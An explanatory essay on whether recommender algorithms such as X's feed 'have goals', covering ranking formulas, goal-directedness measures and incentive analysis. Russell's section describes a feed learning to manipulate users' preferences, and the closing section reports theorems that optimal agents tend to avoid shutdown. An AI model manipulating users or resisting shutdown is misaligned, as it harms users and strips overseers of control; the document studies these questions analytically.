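# When it is warranted to say that a deployed algorithm has goals

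## The parts of a deployed algorithm that could have a goal

"The algorithm wants engagement" is a common explanation of why a social media feed shows one post rather than another. The algorithm here is a recommender system, software that chooses and orders the items a user sees. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes how such systems run social media feeds, news apps, streaming services, online shops and advertising. People often say that these systems want, seek or try to do things, and they talk the same way about chatbots and about AI in general, as in "AI seeks power". This goal-talk is often harmless shorthand, but it can also imply a prediction, for instance that a feed will find a new way to hold people's attention if the company closes off the old one.

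It is warranted to say that a system has a goal when the goal predicts the system's behaviour better than the best description without goals, especially after circumstances have changed. To check this, we need to know what is supposed to have the goal, and "the algorithm" can refer to several things. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that even a single platform's recommendation algorithm is a suite of algorithms.

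### How a feed chooses posts

X, formerly Twitter, publishes code and documentation for its "For You" feed, which makes it a convenient example. When a user opens the app, the software first gathers candidate posts. According to X (2026), a component named Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another named Phoenix searches the rest of the platform. Phoenix turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose numbers best match those of the user. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts.

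The next part is a trained model, a network whose parameters engineers have fitted to data. For each candidate post, the model predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, mute its author or report it, among other actions. It also estimates how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026, puts the number of separate predictions at about sixty.

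Sixty predictions do not yet put posts in order. For that, a formula multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

X's engineers set the weights. After computing the sum, the algorithm adjusts some scores. For example, it reduces the score of a second post by the same author to 62.5% of its original value, and the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow to 75%. About 35 of a few thousand candidate posts reach the user.

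All of this happens in the moment after someone opens the app. Over days and weeks, the operator (the company that builds, adjusts and runs the system) also changes the system, and it mostly decides which changes to keep by A/B testing. It gives a change to a random subset of users and compares them with a control group, for example by counting how many open the app on a given day. Narayanan describes an example from Facebook in early 2021. The company had trained a model to recognise posts that users considered "bad for the world" and used it to push them down the feed. The first version worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker one. Facebook based that decision on app opens, which are not one of the interactions that its ranking formula added up.

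A company's competitors also influence its algorithm. After TikTok succeeded with an almost purely algorithmic feed, Instagram and Facebook came under pressure to move in the same direction. Instagram did, but had to reverse some of the changes after users protested.

### Three meanings of "objective"

Engineers use "objective" to mean the quantity they build a system to increase. Stray and colleagues note that most AI technologies optimise some set of metrics, and that one platform may use different recommenders, with different objectives, for its content and its advertisements. Even a single feed has objectives in three senses, which people tend to confuse when they talk about its goals.

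One candidate is the training loss, a measure of error that training pushes down. Some systems instead use a reward, which training pushes up. A common loss for predicted probabilities is the log loss. If the model gave an action probability p, the penalty is −log p when the user takes the action and −log(1 − p) when the user does not. If users like a certain kind of post one time in ten, a model that predicts 0.10 has an average loss of 0.325, and a model that predicts 0.20 has an average loss of 0.362. Training rewards accurate predictions and gives no extra reward when more people press the like button, so "wants engagement" is a poor account of what training rewards here, even though every number the model outputs is about engagement.

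The scoring formula is an objective in a different sense, and this one really does rise with engagement. In 2018, Facebook began to rank posts by a score called "meaningful social interactions", in which a reshare weighed 30 times as much as a like. The stated aim was to show people more from friends and family. Posts that provoked outrage gained reach instead, and in 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Such changes are routine. Platforms adjust their ranking weights frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

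Another part is the launch metric, the measured result the operator uses to decide whether to keep a change to the product. In the Facebook case, this was app opens. The same launch metric can lead to opposite decisions depending on when the operator reads it. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, so a team that looked after two weeks would have kept a change that it would have dropped after a year.

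### A worked example

Suppose a feed could show either of two posts first. The trained model predicts a 0.10 probability that the user will like post A and a 0.01 probability that the user will reply to it. For post B, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.04.

| Weight on a like | Weight on a reply | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 |

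B ranks well above A with the first pair of weights and below it with the second. The model produced the same four numbers both times, so the preference for replies was in the formula. Someone who saw only the first feed might well say that the algorithm likes arguments.

The ratio of one to ten is realistic. X added its weights to the public code in August 2026, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* relayed from TechCrunch. Social Media Today listed them as 0.5 for a like, about 5 for a reply, about 20 for copying a post's link, and −234 for a report. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of what people have already done, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

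X has also made a change close to the worked example for its real users. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced a "small tweak" to show people more posts from their mutual follows (Engadget, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, 2026). According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the published code raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by mutual follows. Suppose that the author of post A is a mutual follow and the author of post B is a stranger. Before the tweak, X's weights gave A a score of 0.10 and B a score of 0.225. After it, A scores 0.25 and B still scores 0.225, so A now ranks above B, again without any change in the predictions.

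Bier later wrote that angry replies had been causing people to see more ragebait, and that the boost had cut it by an order of magnitude. The comment appears in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The estimate is Bier's own, and Bier also called the boost "15x", although the published code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. Still, the arithmetic would lead one to expect a reduction in ragebait.

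The model and the formula become less separate over time, because changing the formula's weights eventually affects the model. Users see different posts and react to different things, and their reactions become data for the next round of training.

### Which parts companies have merged

X has removed every hand-engineered feature from its system, and its model, Phoenix, now handles both the wider search for candidates and the ranking. The weighted sum is still a separate step. Tencent's ranker, described in *TGR* (2026), borrows its architecture from generative models but still produces one score per item. Tencent is also working on a single model that would decide the whole list.

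Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users, replaced its chain of retrieval and ranking models with one model that generates recommendations directly (Deng, Wang and colleagues, *OneRec*, 2025). The company tuned this model with a reward model, a second network that predicts users' reactions, and watch time rose by 1.6%. A later version, described in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that receive a higher reward. Adding a reward called the P-Score raised watch time by a further 0.21% in Kuaishou's main app and 0.71% in its Lite app.

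The music service Yandex Music merged its stages differently. In *Gryphon-v2* (2026), one model replaces more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking stages. Its engineers trained the ranking part to reproduce the scores of a larger "teacher" model, which they use only in training and which reflects the preferences of the production ranking system. Active users rose by 1.41% in the A/B test.

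*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) lists as an advantage of merging that the whole system can share one optimisation objective. After a merger, a preference such as the one for replies can be stored in the model's parameters. An engineer who wants to remove it may have no separate weight to edit, and would have to change the reward or the teacher and train again. OneRec's training also rewards it for picking items that score well, whereas a pure predictor is rewarded for accurate guesses. The idea that the model itself has a goal is therefore more plausible for OneRec than for Phoenix, though a reward in training does not settle what a model has learned. In both mergers the launch metric stayed outside the model, and people at Kuaishou and Yandex still judged the new model by watch time or active users.

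### Three candidates for the goal

If a deployed algorithm has the goal of engagement, that goal could belong to the trained model, the operator, or selection pressure. The operator's staff chose the scoring formula and the launch metric, so on this reading "the algorithm wants engagement" means that the company has set engagement as the objective. Selection pressure is a systematic tendency for some models, features or companies to survive and spread more than others. A/B testing is also a selection process, and the operator picks its criterion, but nobody picked the criterion by which users and advertisers leave one company for another.

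None of these is a person, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett offered an influential way to credit such things with goals. He called it the intentional stance, and it means predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting sensibly on them. Someone playing against a chess program cannot trace its code during the game, but can assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and so predict that it will protect its queen. Dennett contrasted this with predicting a thing from its physical make-up or from what its designers built it to do. The design alone is enough to predict what an alarm clock will do. The description of the pipeline above is also an account of what designers built, so attributing goals to a feed has to help predict something that this account would miss. Researchers have since proposed formal tests for this. The system does not need a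 brain, so one can try the stance on a company as readily as on a network.

The three readings lead to different expectations when someone replaces a part:

| Replacement | If the trained model has the goal | If the goal is the operator's objective | If selection pressure supplies the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model, with the same formula and launch metric | The feed's tendencies change with the model | The feed soon favours the same kinds of post as before | The feed soon favours the same kinds of post as before |
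| A new formula or launch metric, with the same model | The model keeps pushing towards its old goal | The feed follows the new numbers | The feed follows the new numbers until the company loses users to rivals, and then drifts back |
| A new company in charge | The goal comes along if the model does | The feed changes if the new operator chooses differently | The new company ends up with much the same feed |

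Posts A and B can illustrate the middle row. If the trained model sought replies, then after the engineers cut the reply weight from 10 to 1, it could keep B on top only by distorting its predictions, for example by putting B's chance of a like above 0.07 when the true rate is 0.05. Engineers could detect this by comparing the predictions with what users later do. A model that only predicts would keep giving 0.05, and B would lose the top spot.

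The operator's objective is harder to distinguish from selection pressure. Facebook's decision to weaken its "bad for the world" model is consistent with both. The company may have cared about app opens because its managers had chosen that measure, or because any company that let app opens fall would have lost business to TikTok. Outside researchers can audit a feed to establish what it promotes, but either cause could produce the same feed. Separating the two would require an operator that changed its metric and could safely ignore its rivals, or several operators under the same competition.

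## The view that goals may be ascribed wherever they predict behaviour

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. On this view, a feed could have the goal of engagement even if no part of its code represents that goal, and so could a company whose managers never wrote it down.

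To apply the intentional stance, we work out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. This usually narrows down what it might do without identifying a single action. In most chess positions, for example, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are reasonable. Dennett is willing to use the method on clams and even on lightning. An electrician once worked out how to protect Dennett's water pump by supposing that lightning looks for the best way to the ground.

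### The lectern

One worry is that this method works on everything. Dennett gives the example of a lectern in a lecture room. If we treat the lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. The prediction is useless, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

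A goal ascribed to a feed can fit its behaviour without predicting it. "The algorithm wants to show each user exactly the posts that it shows" fits every feed and does not help predict what any of them will do next. "The algorithm wants engagement" is just as unhelpful if its defenders wait to see whether likes, replies or visits went up and then call that engagement.

Whether ascribing goals helps prediction may also depend on who is predicting. An engineer can predict a thermostat's behaviour without attributing any wants to it, while someone else may find the wants helpful. Dennett did not accept that something could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. *True Believers* replies with imaginary Martians who know enough physics to predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. The broker could have placed that order in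 countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. Martians who did not notice this would have missed a real pattern, however accurate their predictions were. We are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but Dennett holds that its success or failure is an objective fact.

An engineer with all of a platform's code and parameters is in a similar position to the Martians. The engineer could compute every ranking in advance and still not notice that a very different model in the same place would have produced much the same feed. A complete simulation would predict feeds, and people too, more accurately than any goal could. A fairer choice for "the best description without goals" is therefore one that is about as short as the description with goals and needs about as much information.

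Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it bit by bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white dots, starting with black, which makes five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it is shorter. Ten bits are enough to identify one dot out of 900, so nine stray dots would add only about 90 bits. With more noise, the list of exceptions grows until this description is no shorter than sending every dot.

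If we apply this to goals, the data are a system's behaviour, and the rule is "it does whatever best serves its goal". A goal can therefore be a real pattern even if the system sometimes acts against it. But the same behaviour may also have a short description that does not mention goals, and one real pattern does not rule out another. We have to compare the two descriptions to find out whether the goal is the better one.

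### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made this comparison with Bayes' rule, which turns the success of rival hypotheses in predicting the evidence into probabilities that they are true. They describe a system as a "device" if they give a rule that leads from its inputs to its outputs, and as an "agent" if they give a goal that it optimises. If both are equally likely at the start, then:

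P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device hypotheses were more than 10^14 rules for choosing the next move from the last move and the contents of the square ahead. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons, with some allowance for mistakes. The table gives −ln of the probability that each description assigned to a path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

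| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The path to the magenta balloon was about 940 times as likely under the agent description as under the device description. The triangle that took a long detour to the blue balloon was still classified as an agent, because few simple rules would have led it there at all.

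The path along the walls is the most interesting one for ascribing goals. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts it very well, though the triangle could also be described as wanting to avoid walls. That goal was not one of the four on the list, so the result shows only that a simple rule predicts the path better than wanting a balloon does.

The list also mattered when the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. On this path, the device description scored 64.5 and an agent with one fixed goal scored 92.1, where lower is better, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change its goal, its score improved to 30.3 and the triangle looked like an agent, which is the sense in which their subtitle calls the definition of agency *relative*.

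The method does not require an agent to plan. The policy network of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, can choose good moves without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would require listing an enormous number of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A feed's ranking model also has an enormous number of weights, but a model like X's can be described briefly without goals, as predicting what users will do. The argument for calling AlphaGo an agent therefore does not automatically apply to the ranking model.

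### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving systems a score instead of sorting them into two categories. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it optimises a given utility function than by guessing at random. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

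Their example is a mouse in the middle of a short corridor. Cheese is at the left or right end with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. It goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.

To calculate the score, we need to know what "the mouse is optimising U" predicts. A perfect optimiser would always go to the cheese, but a clumsy mouse can also be after cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider optimisers at every level of success, and for each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as not to assume anything else about the mouse. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) For this mouse, that gives:

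P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

Here β stands for how reliably the mouse pursues U. If β is 0, the mouse is equally likely to go either way, and if β is very large, it almost always goes to the cheese. Setting β = ln 2 best predicts the actual mouse's behaviour, because 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

The last step is to compare this prediction with a coin toss. The prediction gives the mouse's choices an average log probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss would give them ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always went to the cheese would be perfectly predictable, so its average log probability would be 0 and its score would be 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two options.

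These scores measure evidence. Ten choices by the first mouse would typically favour "it is after the cheese" over "it is tossing a coin" by about 7 to 1. Ten choices by the mouse that never misses would favour it by 1,024 to 1. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident, although one could give its score a minus sign. The lectern would score zero, because it has only one option and so there is nothing to predict.

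A system also scores lower for achieving an easy goal. In a grid with a cliff and gusts of wind, MacDermott and colleagues calculated the score of the best possible behaviour for goals of different sizes. It was 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when it covered four. If many ways of behaving would achieve a goal, achieving it is weak evidence of aiming for it. Many kinds of behaviour would get a popular app "engagement" in the broadest sense, so heavy use is weak evidence of what the app is aiming for.

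As a test for goals, the score uses a weak baseline, because it compares the goal with random guessing rather than with the best description that doesn't mention goals. "Go to the side with the cheese four times out of five" predicts the mouse's behaviour exactly as well as the supposed desire for cheese does. The score also covers only observed circumstances, so a rule and a goal can predict the same behaviour in all of them but different behaviour when something changes.

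### The adaptation test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. By this definition, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly does not qualify, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

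In the paper's example, a mouse walks on ice. It goes in the direction it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30. If experimenters change the 0.9 to 0.1, these two probabilities swap. Given many trials to learn about the change, a mouse that is after cheese will start trying to go left, while a mouse with a fixed habit of going right will not.

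To distinguish the goal from the means, Kenton and colleagues would make the cheese independent of the mouse's position and then vary the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

A thermostat alone fails the test, so it is not an agent. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring. The same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is frozen after training and generally does not adapt to new consequences, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different world. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness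 from the process that creates them.

Some systems with frozen parameters are harder to classify because they can still respond to new information in their input. If that information shows what a system's actions now lead to, the system may adapt without retraining.

### What would change in a feed

Suppose angry posts stop bringing users back to an app. Users might still reply to angry posts but no longer open the app the next day to continue the argument, or they might lose interest and stop replying too.

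Suppose post B from the earlier example is angry and post A is calmer. With a weight of 1 on likes and 10 on replies, B scored 0.45 and A scored 0.20. Suppose also that the model predicts likes and replies but not whether users will come back, and that the operator judges changes by how often users open the app.

| What we test | Users still reply but no longer come back | Users also stop replying |
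|---|---|---|
| A frozen ranker | No change: B still scores 0.45 | The model follows the same rule as before, though its predictions may fall as it reads users' newer histories |
| A ranker retrained daily, with fixed weights | No change: B still scores 0.45 | The predicted reply rate for B falls, say from 0.04 to 0.01, and B's score drops to 0.15, below A |
| A ranker with its engineers | A/B tests now favour versions with fewer angry posts, so the engineers might cut the reply weight to 1, which would put A ahead by 0.11 to 0.09 | Retraining demotes B first, and the engineers may later adjust the weights |

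"The algorithm wants people to come back" predicts that B will drop in both cases. For the retrained ranker, that prediction is wrong in the first case, and "it wants replies" predicts better. "It wants people to come back" is right in both cases only if the system includes the engineers who read the A/B test results, and even then the feed may take weeks of tests to change.

The preference for replies is still in the formula, not in the retrained model, which is retrained for accuracy. If engineers retrained a copy of the model every day on the same data without showing its rankings to anyone, the copy would lower its predictions for B just as the original did, although this could not bring in any replies.

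Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design in reinforcement learning that separates prediction from action in a similar way. A "critic", trained only for accuracy, estimates the reward that each action would bring, and an "actor" takes the action with the highest estimate. Together, the two parts try to influence the world to obtain reward. Someone who drew a diagram with the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system does not try to influence the world. Likewise, a ranker as a whole can promote replies even if the ranking model inside it only predicts.

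Where we draw the boundary of the system therefore matters a great deal. Another of their examples is a proposed recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks. This was meant to remove the recommender's incentive to influence the user's opinions. But if engineers fit the model to past clicks, as is common, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommendations. The proposal may still be safe if the user model comes from somewhere else. We cannot distinguish the two cases if our analysis leaves out where the user model came from.

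If an analyst doesn't measure what a system ultimately pursues, the test will label something that leads to it as the goal. An analyst who records app opens but not revenue could conclude that a company wants app opens for their own sake. The procedure also merges agents that share a goal. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a robot helps a human towards an outcome that both value, and their method attributes all the decisions to a single agent. A ranker and its engineers could also come out as one agent if they all work to raise the same metric, and the test would not measure how much of the goal belongs to each.

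### The case for avoiding goal-talk

Some critics would prefer to drop this vocabulary. In the 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott argued that researchers name parts of their programs after the abilities they hope to create, and then mistake the name for the ability. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics", and suggested that a programmer who has called a program's main loop UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still believes that it understands something.

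Suppose we give a feed's ranker a neutral name and say that "G0034 orders posts by a weighted sum of predicted likes, replies and reports." This is a good description. Saying that the ranker has the goal of holding people's attention would add only the suggestion that it will find another way to do so if the company closes off the current one. That suggestion is false of a frozen ranker, so the neutral description is better. But a company that runs A/B tests every week might find another way, and a neutral description of the company would leave out something we want to know.

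The strongest case against all talk of goals is that it is either unnecessary or a guess. If we know how a system works, we can give its formula, training loss and launch metric, and we can use these to decide which part to change. If we do not know how it works, "it wants engagement" sounds like an explanation but may only repeat what we have already seen. I think this is convincing for most statements about a ranker. It is less convincing for the operator, because the plain description would be something like "the company keeps whatever changes raise app opens". A sceptic who accepts that description still accepts that the company has an end and that its means will vary, which is most of what we meant by talking about goals.

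The formal measures partly answer McDermott's complaint, since a system can fail them whatever its makers call it. But people can still read too much into the results. The mouse with a score of 0.19 is slightly more predictable than a coin toss, and a reader who hears it called "goal-directed" may imagine much more than that.

### Missing cheese, finer goals and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise the measures of goal-directedness themselves. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid without any cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally. They conclude that, by these measures, any agent counts as directed towards anything it cannot influence.

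MacDermott and colleagues answer this by proving that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the proof but object that zero is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. The objection seems weaker if we take the score as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues do, because a grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether the mouse likes cheese. We would have to add cheese to find out. Similarly, we cannot learn whether a feed pursues replies while the reply button is switched off.

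A harder problem is deciding how specifically to describe a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it wants the cheese now or later, and whether it only wants to stop being hungry. A feed's goal is just as unclear. It might be replies, time spent, app opens or revenue, and the revenue might be this week's or next year's.

The grid with the cliff shows how such an ambiguity can make a measure misleading. When MacDermott and colleagues had a neural network search for the best-fitting goal instead of specifying one, the score stayed between 32 and 36, even as they made the real goal larger and easier. The best route always led to the nearest goal squares, so the goal of reaching the nearest squares predicted the behaviour better than the reward that the behaviour was designed to maximise. Someone who relied on that description would mispredict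 the behaviour once the nearest squares became unavailable and the designers recalculated the best route.

By a related theorem, a system that affects one outcome only through another scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. A feed that raises revenue only through the time people spend on it will therefore look at least as directed towards time as towards revenue. The adaptation test can do better, because we can ask what would happen if more time stopped leading to more revenue. But it can distinguish only goals that someone has thought of and found a way to separate, and a goal can always be specified more finely. This does not matter for predicting a feed under familiar conditions, but it does under changed conditions, where two goals that used to lead to the same posts may lead to different ones.

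Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, took a step towards settling the matter by looking inside the system. They associate goal-directedness with doing well when rewards are sparse, since a system that rarely receives a reward has to look further ahead. They fine-tuned some language models with feedback on a single word or word fragment in each text, and others with feedback on every word or fragment. They then trained a classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which kind of feedback it had received. The classifier also worked on models fine-tuned on a different dataset.

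Rajcic and Søgaard ran an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. They trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but these did no better than chance. Their explanation is that very different weights can implement the same goal. The experiment is not directly comparable with Xu and Rivera's, which used the signals that pass through a network when it runs, whereas weights are fixed numbers. Even so, recognising how a model was trained is not enough to identify its goal.

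Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. Proponents of the measures accept much of this. Kenton and colleagues write that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the variables in the model. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system without randomness can get the maximum score for "wanting" to perform its own actions, so they see little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces. But how well a description fits is still a matter of fact, and people who agree on what to measure, the rival description and the change to be tested should get the same answer. Those who argue about whether an algorithm wants engagement have often not agreed on any of these.

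Interaction raises the objection that the measures are least able to answer. Suppose a second mouse is after the same cheese, and each mouse watches the other. If one walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To decide which, we would have to model what each mouse expects of the other, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Kenton and colleagues can represent several agents in one model, but they assume each one responds in the best possible way to all the others. The score of MacDermott and colleagues treats everything outside the system as a fixed environment, but a feed's environment changes as creators adapt their posts to the ranking, users change their habits, and rival companies copy whatever works. A feed can therefore keep drifting towards angry posts even if nobody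 who builds it, and no part of the software, is aiming for them.

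## The view that the trained model has the goal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell attributes the goal to the algorithm itself. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that engineers typically design social media algorithms to maximise clicks, and that the best way to get clicks is to change people's preferences, not just discover them. If an algorithm can predict what someone will click on, it can show them more of it, and people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict. So the algorithm learns to modify its environment, here the user's mind, to get more reward. Russell says the consequences include the resurgence of fascism.

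### Russell's argument step by step

The argument combines claims about the objective, about people and about training:

| Step | What it is a claim about |
|---|---|
| Engineers build the feed to maximise clicks | The objective |
| People who are easier to predict click more reliably, and people with extreme views are easier to predict | Users |
| The posts people see can make their preferences more predictable | Users |
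| Making people more predictable would therefore bring in more clicks | The objective, given what users are like |
| The algorithm learns to do this | What training produces |

Together, the rows above the last one describe an incentive, meaning a behaviour that would raise the objective whether or not the model has learned it. Only the last row contains the claim that the model has learned it.

A made-up example shows how the incentive could arise. Suppose a feed shows a user ten political posts a day, each of which leans left or right. A moderate clicks on either kind with probability 0.10. A partisan clicks on posts from one side with probability 0.18 and on posts from the other with probability 0.02. With an even mix of posts, each user clicks once a day on average. If the feed shows the partisan only posts from the favoured side, the average rises to 1.8 clicks a day.

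Turning the moderate into a partisan reduces clicks at first. Suppose it takes 30 days of one-sided posts, which the moderate finds boring and clicks on with probability 0.07. The feed loses 0.3 clicks a day during that month, or 9 in total, and gains 0.8 a day afterwards. It breaks even after another 12 days, and by the end of the year it is 259 clicks ahead.

Whether the objective favours this depends on how far into the future it counts results. If engineers train the model only on whether the user clicks on the current post, one-sided posts score worse with a moderate, at 0.07 against 0.10. Such a model is myopic, because its training counts only the immediate result of each action.

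It also matters whether the training objective is to maximize clicks. A model trained to predict accurately, like the ranking model at X, does not do better on its objective when users are partisan. In the example, its average log loss on the posts it shows would rise from 0.325 to 0.471, because clicks are harder to predict when their probability is 0.18 than when it is 0.10. Russell's first step better fits a system trained on a reward, like Kuaishou's OneRec.

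One-sided posts might also get more clicks straight away, say with probability 0.12. A myopic model would then show them too, and the moderate might become a partisan as a side effect. An outside observer would see the same posts and the same change in the user whether or not the model was working towards that change. Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe this difficulty in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. When a system keeps learning from its users, it is hard to know whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

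### Incentives in a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make the distinction between a means and a side effect precise. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, one node stands for the decision, and others stand for the quantities that the system should maximise. For a feed that maximises clicks, the important path is:

posts shown → the user's opinions after seeing them → clicks

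"Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective" proves that a causal diagram allows an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the objective. In the example of a content recommender, the variable is the user's opinions. More emotional users may be easier to predict, for instance, so the recommender might get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

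The definition behind this theorem compares two situations in which the feed shows the same posts. In one, the user has the opinions that these posts produce, and in the other, the opinions that different posts would have produced. If the expected number of clicks differs between the two for every optimal policy, the feed has an instrumental control incentive over opinions. In the example above, one-sided posts get 1.8 clicks a day from the user they have turned into a partisan. The same posts would get only 0.7 from that user if a mixed feed had left their opinions moderate.

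The feed has no such incentive over the opinions the user held before opening the app. Different opinions might have led to more clicks, but the feed cannot change the past. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), justifies this restriction on the grounds that incentives are supposed to predict behaviour.

A myopic feed has no such incentive over opinions either. Its posts may still change what the user thinks, but too late to affect the click that counts, so no path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to that click. Everitt and colleagues would break the path differently, by having the recommender maximise predicted clicks instead of actual ones, as described earlier.

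This analysis supports the fourth row of the table but can't establish the fifth. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the diagram does not show how strong an incentive is. It would look the same whether changing the user added 259 clicks a year or a tenth of a click. The definition also concerns optimal policies, and a real model may never learn one.

### The same argument about power

People who say that "AI seeks power" often argue similarly that power would help an AI system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, so the system will try to get power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the first half of this argument.

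"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3, so it has more power.

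Suppose a robot can let someone switch it off, or it can go to room A or room B and stay there. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of them, and an optimal robot avoids it in the other four. Staying on is more often optimal because it gives the robot two places to go, so the robot does not need an instinct for survival to avoid being switched off.

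The general theorems cover environments with a finite number of states, where the agent always knows which state it is in. They apply when one set of options contains a copy of another. For any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. For agents that maximise their average reward in the long run, most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

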